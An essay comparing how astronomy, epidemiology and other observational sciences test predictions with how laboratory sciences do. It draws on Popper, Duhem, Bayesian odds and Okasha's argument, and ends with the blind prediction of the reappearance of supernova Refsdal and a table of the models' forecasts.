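# Testing predictions without controlled experiments: astronomy, cosmology, epidemiology and climatology compared with laboratory sciences

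## What a scientific test is, with and without experiments

Scientists test a theory by working out what should happen if it is true and then checking whether it does. Some can arrange that check much more freely than others. A chemist who doubts a reaction can run it again tomorrow with fresh reagents or at another temperature. An astronomer who wants to see the star T Coronae Borealis erupt has to wait. It erupts about every 80 years, last did so in 1946, and had still not erupted by mid-November 2026 (Wood, 2026, *Why hasn't the 'Blaze Star' exploded yet?*).

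Chemists can check a reported reaction by repeating it, but astronomers cannot rerun the explosion of a star. Some chemists have made this check a condition of publishing. According to the ACS Division of Organic Chemistry's page on the journal *Organic Syntheses*, the editors accept a procedure only after one of them has repeated each reaction successfully at least twice in their own laboratory. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* reports that they rejected 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because they could not get close enough to the reported yield or selectivity. The chemists who submitted those procedures had presumably got the results they described, since they knew that an editor would try to repeat them.

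### Experiments and observational sciences

In a controlled experiment, the investigator isolates a system, changes one factor on purpose, and can repeat the procedure. In an observational science, researchers mostly study systems they cannot change on purpose, such as stars, past climates or whole populations. Astronomy, cosmology (the study of the universe as a whole), epidemiology (the study of disease in populations) and climatology are all observational sciences. *Theory and Observation in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) illustrates the difference with a berry. Looking at it on the vine and noting its colour and shape is observation, while squeezing out the juice and adding reagents to test for copper is an experiment.

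The definition includes "mostly" because a single field can use both experimental and non-experimental evidence. Epidemiologists sometimes run randomised trials, which are experiments in which chance decides who gets a vaccine or a drug. Astronomers identify the elements in a star by matching its light against spectra that physicists have measured on Earth. Climatologists likewise rely on laboratory measurements of the wavelengths at which carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Anderl (2015), in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science*, describes astrophysics as mainly applying existing physical theories to the great variety of things in the universe, so much of what an astronomer assumes about a distant gas cloud has already been tested in laboratories.

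Some studies are hard to classify as either experiments or observations. Researchers have imaged the inside of the Great Pyramid of Giza by surrounding it with detectors and recording the cosmic rays that pass through. The detectors come from experimental particle physics, but the rays occur naturally and the researchers don't manipulate the pyramid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the label hardly matters for judging such a result. Whether deliberate control makes evidence stronger is a separate dispute, but both kinds of study need predictions that can fail.

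### Predictions that could fail

The best-known account of what makes a theory testable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He held that a testable theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) argued that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them. He wanted to count only those that come from risky predictions, which would probably be wrong if the theory behind them were false.

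His model case was the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars close to the sun's edge should appear slightly further from it than they really are. The sun's glare normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse, photograph them again at night when the sun is elsewhere, and measure how far the positions differ. Popper argued that the theory would have been refuted if Arthur Eddington's expedition had found that the effect was definitely absent. He admitted in a footnote that this was a little too simple, since the older physics could also yield about half the shift if light was treated as a stream of particles. The test therefore depended on the size of the shift as well as its existence.

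The example that did most to shape Popper's idea of a good test was an observation, made during the solar eclipse of 1919. Astronomers did not move the sun or any star to make it, and the moon's orbit set the date.

He contrasted it with the psychology of Freud and of Alfred Adler. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared commit a crime and the other that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either school would have had trouble explaining, and he considered this a weakness of the theories, although their admirers considered it a strength. Astrologers avoided refutation differently,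 by making forecasts so vague that they could hardly fail.

By this standard, the lack of experiments does not disqualify a science, because its predictions can still be wrong. For example, a forecast of where a planet will be next Tuesday can turn out to be badly wrong.

### What a failed prediction refutes

If a theory implies that something will happen, and it does not happen, the theory is false. But deriving a prediction from a theory also requires assumptions about instruments or conditions, called auxiliary assumptions. A doctor who reads a fever off a thermometer, for example, relies on some physics about how thermometers respond to heat and assumes that this one works.

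The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the hypotheses used to derive it is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed." One of his examples is Newton's idea that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels those projectiles, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Many people concluded that the projectile theory was false, but Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the system as a whole. The fault might lie in the projectiles or in the assumptions about the forces, and Duhem thought physicists who cared enough could probably have built a projectile theory that fitted the measurement.

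Foucault's experiment was done in a laboratory, so the difficulty is not limited to fields like astronomy and epidemiology. Duhem explained it by comparing a watchmaker with a doctor. The watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one at a time, while the doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the problem from symptoms of the whole body. Duhem thought that all physicists are in the doctor's position. That seems right as a matter of logic, though experimenters do have some of the watchmaker's freedom. Anderl notes that they can hold the condition of interest fixed and vary the rest, and so check the suspect assumptions one by one. An astronomer puzzled by the spectrum of a gas cloud can change the telescope and the analysis but cannot change the cloud.

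Popper knew that a theory's supporters can always save it by adjusting an auxiliary assumption after the fact, but he thought this made the theory less scientific. He also accepted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, that in practice a single contrary observation is never enough to discard a theory, because the observation may be biased or mistaken.

Two cases from astronomy, compared in *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* on the online reference work Arbital, help show when it is reasonable to blame an auxiliary assumption. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. They calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. In 1859 Le Verrier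 reported that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun was shifting by 38 arc-seconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted (later astronomers made it 43). He again kept the theory and suspected another unseen body, this time inside Mercury's orbit. No such planet was found, and half a century later Einstein's theory accounted for the shift without one.

Both proposals gave astronomers something new to look for, so neither was an empty excuse. The discovery of Neptune supported one of them, but astronomers never found the inner planet, so Mercury's orbit remained a problem for Newton's theory. Popper objected to changes in auxiliary assumptions that give scientists nothing new to test.

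### How much a successful prediction adds

"Risky" is a matter of degree, and probability theory gives a way to measure it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under a rival. It enters a simple rule for changing one's mind:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at even odds, 1 to 1, on whether a theory is true. An event is sure to happen if the theory is true and has a 5% chance if it is false. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20, so the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of the theory, a probability of about 95%.

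If the prediction was vague, so that the event had an 80% chance of happening anyway, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25. The odds move from even to 5 to 4, which is a probability of about 56%. It would take 14 independent successes like this to raise the odds more than the single risky one did.

Arbital uses the same arithmetic to show what is wrong with a theory that fits everything. In its dialogue, one character holds that rocks do what they want. His theory fits a dropped rock going down, going up or doing something else equally well, so it can give each outcome only a third of the probability, which amounts to saying "I don't know". His friend gives "down" a probability of 95%. When the rock falls, the result favours her prediction over his by about 3 to 1. To gain that advantage she had to give the other outcomes less probability than he did, so if the rock had flown upwards, the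 result would have favoured his theory by about 13 to 1.

The calculation can also include Duhem's point. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a wrong auxiliary assumption spoils the prediction, the event is only 90% probable even if the theory is true. Success then multiplies the odds on the theory by 18 instead of 20, which is a small difference. The effect on a failed prediction is larger. With perfect auxiliary assumptions, failure would have ruled the theory out, but now it leaves odds of about 9.5 to 1 against. The less reliable the auxiliary assumptions are, the less a failure counts against the theory.

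The rule also suggests that a laboratory scientist can combine many modest ratios by repeating an experiment, provided that the runs do not all share one fault. Someone who studies an event that happens once a century needs a large ratio from each occurrence, which usually means predicting something precise or several different things about the same event.

This reasoning requires an accurate probability for the result under the rival hypothesis, which is easy to get wrong in studies of populations. A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can create a misleading association. For example, if smoking leads people to drink more coffee, coffee drinkers will get more lung cancer even if coffee does nothing to the lungs. An investigator who considers only chance as the rival may think such an association has a 5% probability if coffee is harmless.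 Including smoking in the rival hypothesis makes the association nearly as probable if coffee is harmless as if it is harmful. The ratio of the two probabilities then falls towards 1, and a bigger study of the same kind will not raise it.

Few methods deal with this problem as well as random assignment. If chance decides who gets the treatment, Anderl explains, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the effects of confounders should cancel out, including confounders nobody has thought of. Investigators who cannot assign treatments have to measure the likely confounders and allow for them, or look for cases in which natural or social events have produced a fair comparison.

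### Predictions about the past

A prediction must concern evidence that nobody has yet seen, or at least that nobody used in building the theory, but it can be about the past. A retrodiction is a statement about the past that is derived from a theory and tested by such evidence. For example, nobody can repeat the extinction of the dinosaurs, but the theory that an asteroid killed them has consequences for what geologists should find in the ground. Anderl cites two such traces: a layer of sediment rich in iridium (a metal that points to an extraterrestrial source) and the Chicxulub crater in the Gulf of Mexico. If the iridium prompted the theory, it cannot also test it independently, but a crater of the right age and size can.

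Astronomers reason in much the same way about gas clouds. Suppose the light from a cloud contains unusually broad spectral lines, and its atoms or molecules are in highly excited states. A collision with debris from an old stellar explosion would explain both. Several clouds moving at different speeds along the same line of sight would explain the broad lines but not easily the excitation. A collision should also produce other lines typical of shocked gas, which astronomers can look for. If those lines are missing, that counts against the collision explanation.

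Predictions should be tested on unseen evidence because people are good at adjusting a story to facts they already have. According to Arbital, this matters more for some theories than for others. Newton's theory accounted for the tides and the elliptical orbits of the planets, which astronomers already knew about, but it still deserved credit because anyone could derive the same results from the same laws. Newton might have fitted his laws to those facts, but once the laws were stated, he could not change what followed from them. A loosely worded theory can be reinterpreted to fit the evidence, so it is much more important to write down its predictions before looking.

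### Waiting time, detection time and uptake time

Waiting time is the time between stating a prediction and making the observation that can test it. For Neptune it was short, because the planet was already in the sky and Galle had only to point a telescope at the right spot. A theory about the remote past can also be tested quickly, because traces of the event may already be in the ground, but a forecast about the next century cannot.

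Errors bring two further delays. Detection time runs from the publication of an error until later work reveals it, and uptake time runs from that work until researchers stop relying on the mistaken result. Suppose a group publishes a wrong distance to a galaxy in 2000. Another group shows in 2006 that the first misjudged its calibration, but other astronomers keep using the old figure until 2015. The detection time is six years and the uptake time is nine.

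Waiting time, detection time and uptake time have different causes, and the lack of experiments does not explain them all. Waiting time depends largely on how often the thing under study happens, how fast it changes, and whether the evidence exists yet. Detection time also depends on whether anyone has the data and a reason to check, and uptake time on whether other researchers hear of the correction and accept it. The editors of *Organic Syntheses* catch some errors before publication, so detection time never starts for those errors. A chemist could often repeat a reaction from an ordinary journal within a week of reading about it, but if nobody does, a mistake in it can last as long as a mistake in astronomy.

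## Does controlled manipulation give stronger evidence?

Many philosophers of science think that a result is stronger evidence when the investigator has brought about the conditions herself. On this view, a chemist who can repeat a reaction within a week has better evidence than an astronomer has, and sciences like cosmology are at a disadvantage however careful their researchers are. Critics reply that manipulation is only one way of getting good evidence, and not always the best one.

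### Creating phenomena and controlling them

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that experimental scientists create phenomena by producing regular effects isolated from the messy world outside the laboratory. In *Extragalactic Reality* (1989), he argued that astrophysicists cannot create phenomena but can "save" them, an old expression for finding a theory that fits the appearances, whether or not the things it describes exist. Boyd and Matthiessen, in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, quote him as concluding that "astronomy is not a natural science at all."

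His reason concerned what we should believe exists. Allzén (2023) explains in *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* that Hacking thought scientists were entitled to believe in an unseen thing when they could use it as a tool to investigate something else. Physicists do this with electrons, but nobody can do it with a galaxy. Allzén points out that this rules out belief in nearly everything beyond the solar system. That would include the black hole in Cygnus X-1, an intensely flickering X-ray source that a satellite detected in 1970. Astronomers inferred the black hole after finding a large mass packed into a small region there. Most astronomers now accept that black holes exist, and they reached that conclusion without manipulating one. But a dispute about which things are real does not settle how strongly an observation supports a theory.

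In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy defend a more moderate position, which is only about testing hypotheses. Their main example is an experiment Isaac Newton did at home in the 1660s. Newton let a narrow beam of sunlight through a hole in a window shutter and passed it through a prism, which spread it into a spectrum on a screen. A hole in that screen let a small part of the spectrum through to a second prism, which threw it onto another screen. Newton could choose which part got through by turning the first prism. If sunlight were all of one kind, his choice should have made no difference to where the light landed on the second screen. It did, and he concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

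Currie and Levy find three kinds of control in Newton's prism experiment. Newton isolated a beam from the surrounding light, he manipulated the beam by turning the prism, and anyone with two prisms could repeat the procedure. By repeating it with small changes, he learned that the position of the light depended on the angle of the prism and how it did so.

Control is not enough by itself. A programmer can rerun a computer model of a galaxy at will, but the model is not a real galaxy. Newton used real sunlight, and he had no reason to think that the light at his window was unusual. In Currie and Levy's terms, it was a specimen, a typical instance of what he wanted to understand. They argue that experimenters have both control and specimens, while modellers have only control and observers have only specimens.

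Currie and Levy apply this to natural experiments too, in which nature or society exposes comparable cases to different conditions. Flowering plants, for example, have evolved into parasites several times, and the biologist Lindell Bromham has compared each of these lineages to one run of an experiment on whether parasites evolve faster. Currie and Levy accept that such cases can support a hypothesis, but they object that there are seldom enough of them and that researchers can't produce another with a single detail changed. They also admit that they are describing experiments at their best. If preparing a specimen changes the property under study, the result is weaker evidence about the world outside the laboratory.

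### Confounders nobody has thought of

Newton did not need to randomise anything, because he had a fairly good idea of what could affect his beam. But a doctor testing a drug knows only some of the many things that affect recovery.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 patients carry an undiscovered gene that speeds recovery. Doctors who choose who gets the drug may favour patients who look strong, and so give it to a disproportionate number of carriers. If a random draw splits the patients into two groups of 500 instead, each group should get about 100 carriers, and about 95% of such draws will put between 88 and 112 in each. Boge adds in *Re-Assessing the Experiment / Observation-Divide* that the draw also stops investigators from unconsciously picking a group that would have done better anyway.

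The balance is only approximate, and it is poor in small trials. If four of 20 patients are carriers, there is a 9% chance that all four will land in the same group.

Boyd and Matthiessen accept that this is a good argument for randomised trials in people. They add that the argument is strongest where investigators know least about possible confounders, and that observers can get some of the same benefit by choosing their comparisons well. They cite astronomers studying what distinguishes active galaxies, which are bright at radio wavelengths, from inactive ones. The astronomers compared active galaxies with inactive ones of similar shape and brightness, and avoided selecting the inactive galaxies by features of their light that might have biased the result.

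Matching galaxies on shape and brightness is sensible, and it balances those two properties and anything correlated with them. Unlike a random draw, it gives no protection against a factor that is unrelated to either and that nobody has considered. How much this matters depends on how many such factors there are likely to be, and there are probably fewer for galaxies than for people.

### Okasha's argument from probability

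Okasha (2011), in *Experiment, Observation, and the Confirmation of Laws*, gives a different argument that does not depend on confounders. He starts from the familiar idea that a theory gains support when its predictions come true. The odds form of Bayes' theorem appears to justify this idea, because if a theory implies a result that might not have occurred if the theory were false, the likelihood ratio is greater than 1.

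This works only if the investigator learns nothing beyond the predicted result, and usually she learns more. Okasha gives the example of four gentlemen who leave their hats at the door of a party, and the hypothesis that each goes home in someone else's hat. If we learn only that the first three took other people's hats, the hypothesis becomes more probable. But if we learn that the first took the second's hat, the second took the third's and the third took the first's, the only hat left is the fourth gentleman's own. The hypothesis is then false, although three of its predictions came true.

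A law of the form "all Fs are G" implies only that if a particular object is F, it is also G. It does not imply that the object is F, or that it is G. Someone who discovers that an object is both F and G has therefore learned more than the law predicted, and, as with the hats, the extra information may count against the law. If she already knew that the object was F and now discovers that it is G, she has learned exactly what the law predicted, and the law must become more probable as long as the outcome was in doubt.

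Okasha thinks experimenters are typically in this better position because they make their objects F. To test whether impure water boils above 100°C, a chemist can take pure water, add impurities and heat it. She knows the sample is impure before she learns its boiling point. Nobody can turn an object into a meteorite to test the claim that all meteorites landing on Earth are more than 5 cm across. An observer who comes across a large meteorite learns at the same time that it is a meteorite and that it is large.

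### Two worlds of crows

Finding a black crow can count *against* the claim that all crows are black. The statistician I. J. Good had already given an example in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967), where he imagined that we live in one of two worlds and do not know which. The first three rows below are his numbers, and the last two follow from them.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
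| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a random bird is a black crow | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a random crow is black | 1 | about 0.999 |

All crows are black in World 1 but not in World 2. Suppose we pick a bird at random from all the birds, and it turns out to be a black crow. That was about ten times as likely in World 2, so if we started at even odds, the probability that all crows are black has fallen from 50% to about 9%.

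Suppose instead that we pick a crow and it is black. This outcome was certain in World 1 and had a probability of 1,000/1,001 in World 2. The likelihood ratio now favours World 1, as Okasha's argument requires, but only by 1.001 to 1. The probability of the law rises from 50% to about 50.02%.

The two results differ because crows are rarer in World 1. When we pick from all the birds, getting a crow at all is evidence for World 2, and it far outweighs the little we learn from its colour. When we deliberately pick a crow, we learn only from its colour. Similarly, an experimenter who adds salt to her water learns nothing from this about how common salty water is.

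The philosopher Carl Hempel (1967) objected in *The White Shoe* that the example depends on what we already know about the two worlds. He held that the statement "this is a crow and it is black", taken without any other information, does support the law. That may be right, but scientists almost always have other information. They usually have some idea of how common a thing should be if their theory is true.

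Okasha's argument shows that the experimenter's result must favour the law, but not that it must favour it by much. With Good's numbers, each black crow favours the law by only 1.001 to 1, so it would take about 3,000 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1, if we put each bird back before picking the next. If the rival hypothesis had been that half of all crows are white, each black crow would have counted 2 to 1, and five would have been enough. The strength of a test depends on how likely the prediction was to fail if the law were false, whether or not the experimenter made the object F.

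Okasha considers another objection. Bayesian updating gives the same final answer whether someone learns that an object is F and then that it is G, or learns both at once, so the order should not matter. He replies that a chemist who makes pure water impure has not *discovered* that it is impure. She knew that it was pure before she acted, and Bayes' theorem does not describe changes of that kind. This seems right for the chemist, but it leaves open whether an observer can also arrange to know that something is F before she finds out whether it is G.

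### How observers reach the same position

Okasha imagines an ornithologist who wants to test whether all ravens are black and visits a sanctuary that keeps only ravens. He knows that any bird there is a raven before he looks at its colour, so each black one must support the law. Okasha concludes that the ornithologist has done a rudimentary experiment. He says the same about Eddington, who travelled to the island of Príncipe for the eclipse of 1919 because he knew that starlight passing close to the sun would be visible there.

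This concession removes most of the contrast between experimental and observational sciences. Boyd and Matthiessen cannot think of an observational science that still depends on simply coming across things. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, points out that many experimenters do not make their objects F either. For example, to test whether socially intelligent animals are also good at reasoning about causes, researchers choose animals that did well in earlier studies of social intelligence and give them a new task. The calculation depends only on what the researcher already knew, not on how she came to know it.

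In practice, observers still have to find their Fs without using G to find them. If the ornithologist looks for ravens by scanning the treetops for black shapes, he will miss any white ones, so the black ravens on his list will give no support to the law that all ravens are black. An experimenter who makes her own Fs does not have this problem.

Some laboratory scientists, however, cannot produce the cases they need on demand. Boge gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists produce by smashing protons together at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They control the collisions very precisely, but they cannot make a given collision produce a Higgs boson. They have to pick out the events that look as if they involved one and measure the particle's mass from those. They are selecting cases, as in the raven sanctuary, although they can do this well only because they know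 the conditions of the collisions in such detail.

### Features that observations and experiments can share

If manipulation doesn't make evidence strong, something else must explain why good experiments work so well. Boyd and Matthiessen consider one method better than another if it can reliably distinguish between more of the competing hypotheses, and they suggest several features that help. One is a clear signal, which an astronomer can get by taking a longer exposure or cooling the telescope's detector. Another is knowledge of the background, meaning unwanted contributions to the data from identifiable sources. A third is studying something under a wide variety of conditions.

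Their main illustration is research on neutrinos, particles that very rarely interact with matter. Nuclear reactors make neutrinos in large numbers but also produce a lot of background noise. The IceCube observatory looks for high-energy neutrinos from space, using light detectors buried in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. A larger detector proposed for the Pacific Ocean should catch more of them, but researchers would have to allow for the light that sea creatures give off. To choose between these projects, physicists have to compare the signal with the background noise in each, and it matters little whether people or stars made the neutrinos. Some conditions also exist only in space, because no accelerator on Earth can reach the energies involved.

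Boyd and Matthiessen accept that isolating, manipulating and repeating often improve all of these features. They disagree with Currie and Levy about how often observers can do as well. Currie and Levy say that nature very rarely supplies enough well-varied cases. Boyd and Matthiessen answer that this depends on the subject. Mass extinctions are extremely rare, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, and faster than people could produce them. Neither pair counts such cases, so the general claim remains unproved. When comparing sciences, it may be better to ask about each kind of event separately.

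Mikhalevich emphasizes control. She thinks a study is strong when it separates the thing of interest from possible confounders, and that investigators can do this without manipulating what they study. Sometimes they use a division that already exists in society, as John Snow did when he traced cholera to London's water supply. Sometimes they design their instruments to separate the two. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, tiny disturbances of space predicted by Einstein's theory, with two instruments 3,000 kilometres apart. A passing lorry may shake one of them but not the other, so physicists look for a signal that appears in both. In 2015 they detected one from the collision of two black holes, which they could not manipulate.

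Mikhalevich would call LIGO's work an experiment, partly because she thinks money and prestige go to fields that people regard as experimental. This argument is about how to use the word "experiment". LIGO's work still differs from a controlled experiment in the narrower sense, where the investigator changes one factor on purpose, even if both produce excellent evidence. Mikhalevich also draws on the philosopher Carol Cleland's defence of the historical sciences, whose researchers look for a trace that clearly favours one explanation of the past over the others.

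### When manipulation destroys information

The critics argue that observers can do as well as experimenters, and in some cases observers can do better. Boyd and Matthiessen report a mathematical result by Peter Spirtes and colleagues, who study how to infer causes from data. They showed that if researchers have measured the right other variables, observation can sometimes distinguish a case where X causes Y from one where a hidden factor influences both, even when intervening on X cannot.

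This result is easier to understand when X affects Y in both arrangements and the question is whether there is also a hidden factor. If X had no effect on Y, changing X would quickly reveal that. Suppose that exercise improves sleep, and we want to know whether some unmeasured aspect of health also leads people both to exercise more and to sleep better. Suppose too that living far from a gym discourages exercise but has no other effect on sleep and no connection with health.

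An observer can test for a hidden factor by comparing the sleep of people who exercise equally but live at different distances from a gym. If there is a hidden factor, people who exercise a lot despite living far from a gym will tend to be unusually healthy, so they should sleep better than equally active people who live next door to one. Otherwise, the two groups should sleep equally well.

If an investigator assigns the exercise instead, health and distance no longer influence how much anyone does, so the pattern disappears. The trial shows that exercise improves sleep, which is true in either case, but it can't show why people ordinarily exercise, because the investigator decided how much they did.

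The result depends on knowing that distance affects sleep only through exercise, and such knowledge is often hard to get. The result refutes the idea that an intervention is always at least as informative as an observation, but it does not show that observation is usually better. The trial is still the more direct way to find out how much exercise improves sleep.

Boge describes how researchers at the Hawthorne plant of the Western Electric Company dimmed the lights step by step to see how lighting affected productivity. Output did not fall until the room was about as bright as moonlight. Later analysts suggested that the attention the workers were getting had raised their motivation enough to offset the poor light. A hidden observer can avoid this problem, but people who know they are in an experiment often guess at its purpose, even when the experimenter misleads them about it.

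Boge's clearest examples involve people, who can react to being studied. Newton's observation of sunlight did not change its composition. Biologists face a similar problem when cutting or staining tissue for a microscope creates features that were not there before, although Boge says it is unclear whether observation in the wild could supply the missing information. Astronomers avoid this problem because looking at a star does not disturb it.

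### What an experimenter still gains

Mikhalevich thinks the real benefits of intervention are practical. An experimenter doesn't have to wait, and can sometimes produce things, such as new particles, that would never otherwise have appeared on Earth. Better instruments can also let observers reach otherwise inaccessible things. As an example of convenience, she cites Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who watched a troop of baboons in Botswana for several years and concluded that the animals keep track of one another's rank. To rule out simpler explanations, they spliced recordings together so that a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one. Other baboons looked towards the sound for longer than they did when they heard a normal exchange. Mikhalevich argues that if enough such reversals had happened naturally, Cheney and Seyfarth would have had the same evidence without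 playing recordings.

That is correct for each individual case, but it understates how much the loudspeaker helped them. Suppose that each reversal doubles the odds in favour of their hypothesis, and that one occurs naturally each year. Researchers who can stage ten independent reversals in a week multiply the odds by 1,024, while those who wait for natural reversals need ten years to get as far. Each case is equally strong, but convenience shortens the wait, so the experimenters have more evidence at almost any date.

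Boyd and Matthiessen might answer that the comparison is pointless where no experiment is possible. They hold that we should call a method superior only if some researcher could choose it, and no astrophysicist can choose to crash two galaxies together. This is good advice for someone planning a study, but someone deciding how far to trust cosmology and chemistry can reasonably ask whether cosmologists have less evidence, even if they could not have done anything about it.

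According to the probability argument, a fact that was unlikely under the rival theory is equally strong evidence whether it comes from observation or experiment. But experimenters can produce cases when they want them, vary one thing at a time and, if they can randomise, protect against confounders they have never thought of. Observers have to make up for lacking these advantages with background knowledge about which other factors are at work, what else could produce the signal, and how the cases came to their attention. This is easy for an astronomer predicting an eclipse, since few things disturb the moon's orbit and astronomers understand them well. It is much harder for someone studying whether coffee causes heart disease, because coffee drinkers differ from other people in many ways.

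## Astronomy: predictions with a date

To predict an eclipse, astronomers need a law of motion and a set of starting conditions. They measure where the sun, the Earth and the moon are and how fast each is moving. They use the law of gravitation to calculate how those speeds will change over the next short interval, move the three bodies forward a little, and repeat the calculation. This gives the time of the eclipse and the strip of the Earth's surface where the moon's shadow will fall. Other dated predictions in astronomy also use a law and starting conditions, but the law may be a rough model, such as one of how gas piles up on a star, and the starting conditions may be very hard to measure.

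### Comets and unseen planets

In 1705 Edmond Halley concluded that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682, which had followed nearly the same path, were a single comet, and he expected it back around the end of 1758. The gaps between its appearances differed by more than a year, mainly because Jupiter and Saturn pull on it as it passes. Alexis Clairaut, Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute spent months calculating these pulls by hand, and Clairaut announced that the comet would come closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. An amateur astronomer in Saxony saw it on Christmas Day 1758, 16 years after Halley's death, and it came closest to the sun on 13 March 1759.

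Le Verrier reversed this kind of calculation, working from a disturbance in Uranus's orbit to the body causing it. Galle received Le Verrier's letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune the same day, less than a degree from the predicted position. If the planet could have been anywhere along the band of sky where planets move, the chance of its lying that close was about 1 in 180, so the prediction was risky. Yet some of the assumptions behind it were wrong. Le Verrier had relied on a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets, and the orbit he calculated was on average 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, while the true figure is 30. His predicted planet and the real one happened to lie in almost the same direction in the 1840s, but they would have drifted apart over the following decades.

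Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, and in 1859 a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault told him he had watched a small black dot cross the sun. Le Verrier worked out an orbit of just under 20 days for it and called the planet Vulcan. He later calculated that it might cross the sun on 22 March 1877, but astronomers who watched that day saw nothing. Two observers reported strange objects near the sun during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could find them again. Photographs taken at eclipses up to 1908 showed no such planet either.

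These failures counted against Vulcan, but they did not show what explained Mercury's motion instead. The missing mass might have been a swarm of bodies too small to see. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity fell off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but this did not fit the moon's motion. Mercury's motion was not explained until November 1915, when Einstein applied his new theory of gravitation to it. Le Verrier could not have known from the observations he had in 1859 that the error was in an auxiliary assumption for Uranus but in Newton's theory for Mercury.

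### A supernova that appeared again

A massive cluster of galaxies bends light just as the sun did in the measurements by Eddington's expedition, but on a far larger scale. If the cluster lies in front of a more distant galaxy, light from that galaxy can reach us by several routes, so we see several images of it. In 1964 the Norwegian astrophysicist Sjur Refsdal pointed out that light takes a different time to travel each route, so if a star in the distant galaxy explodes, the explosion should appear in one image after another.

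Treu, Brammer and colleagues (2015), in *"Refsdal" Meets Popper*, explain that the extra travel time has two parts. A bent route is longer than a straight one, and light also loses time when it passes through strong gravity. Images form only in directions where a tiny change of route would leave the total travel time the same. In the simplest case, the delay between two images is proportional to

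D = (1 + z) × (distance to lens) × (distance to source) ÷ (distance from lens to source)

Here z is the redshift of the lens, a measure of how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. The rest of the calculation depends on how much mass the lens contains and how that mass is distributed. That is the difficult part, because most of the mass in a galaxy cluster is dark matter, which astronomers can detect only by its gravity.

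Nobody found a suitable explosion for 50 years. In November 2014, astronomers comparing Hubble Space Telescope images noticed four new points of light around a galaxy in the cluster MACS J1149.5+2223. They were four images of one supernova, which the astronomers named Refsdal, in a spiral galaxy far behind the cluster. The cluster as a whole forms three widely separated images of this spiral, and in one of them the gravity of a single cluster galaxy had split the supernova's light into four.

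That left two images of the spiral in which no supernova had been seen. According to the models, the supernova had already appeared in one of them between 1994 and 2004, too faintly to show up in any existing picture, and had yet to appear in the other.

Treu and colleagues saw a chance for a blind test, in which nobody could adjust a model to fit the answer. Five teams used the same measurements, including the positions of background galaxies that appear more than once and the redshifts of many of them, to produce seven models of the cluster. Three teams (led by Grillo, Oguri and Sharon) built theirs from a few smooth clumps of dark matter plus a smaller one for each galaxy. Diego's team divided much of the mass among the cells of a grid. Zitrin's team assumed that the dark matter follows the starlight. From late July the sun was too close to the cluster in the sky for Hubble to observe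 it, and the teams posted their predictions before observations resumed on 30 October 2015.

Hubble's images of 30 October showed no clear sign of the supernova. In *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, Kelly, Rodney and colleagues (2015) reported a new point of light on 11 December, about 8 arc-seconds from the first four. They then found it faintly in earlier images from 14 November. This was the first correct prediction of when and where a supernova would appear.

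The table gives the seven blind predictions. The delay is measured from S1, one of the images seen in 2014, and the brightness is given as a fraction of S1's. Oguri and Sharon each submitted two models, one using only the most secure background images and one using more. The last row gives the values that Kelly's team published in 2023, after following the new image as it brightened and faded.

| Model | Delay in days | Brightness relative to S1 |
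|---|---|---|
| Diego | 262 ± 55 | 0.31 ± 0.10 |
| Grillo | 361 (+19, −27) | 0.36 (+0.11, −0.09) |
| Oguri, most secure images | 311 ± 24 | 0.27 ± 0.05 |
| Oguri, more images | 336 ± 21 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| Sharon, most secure images | 277 (+11, −21) | 0.25 (+0.05, −0.02) |
| Sharon, more images | 233 (+46, −13) | 0.19 (+0.01, −0.04) |
| Zitrin | 224 ± 262 | 0.31 ± 0.05 |
| Measured | 376 ± 6 | 0.30 (+0.05, −0.03) |

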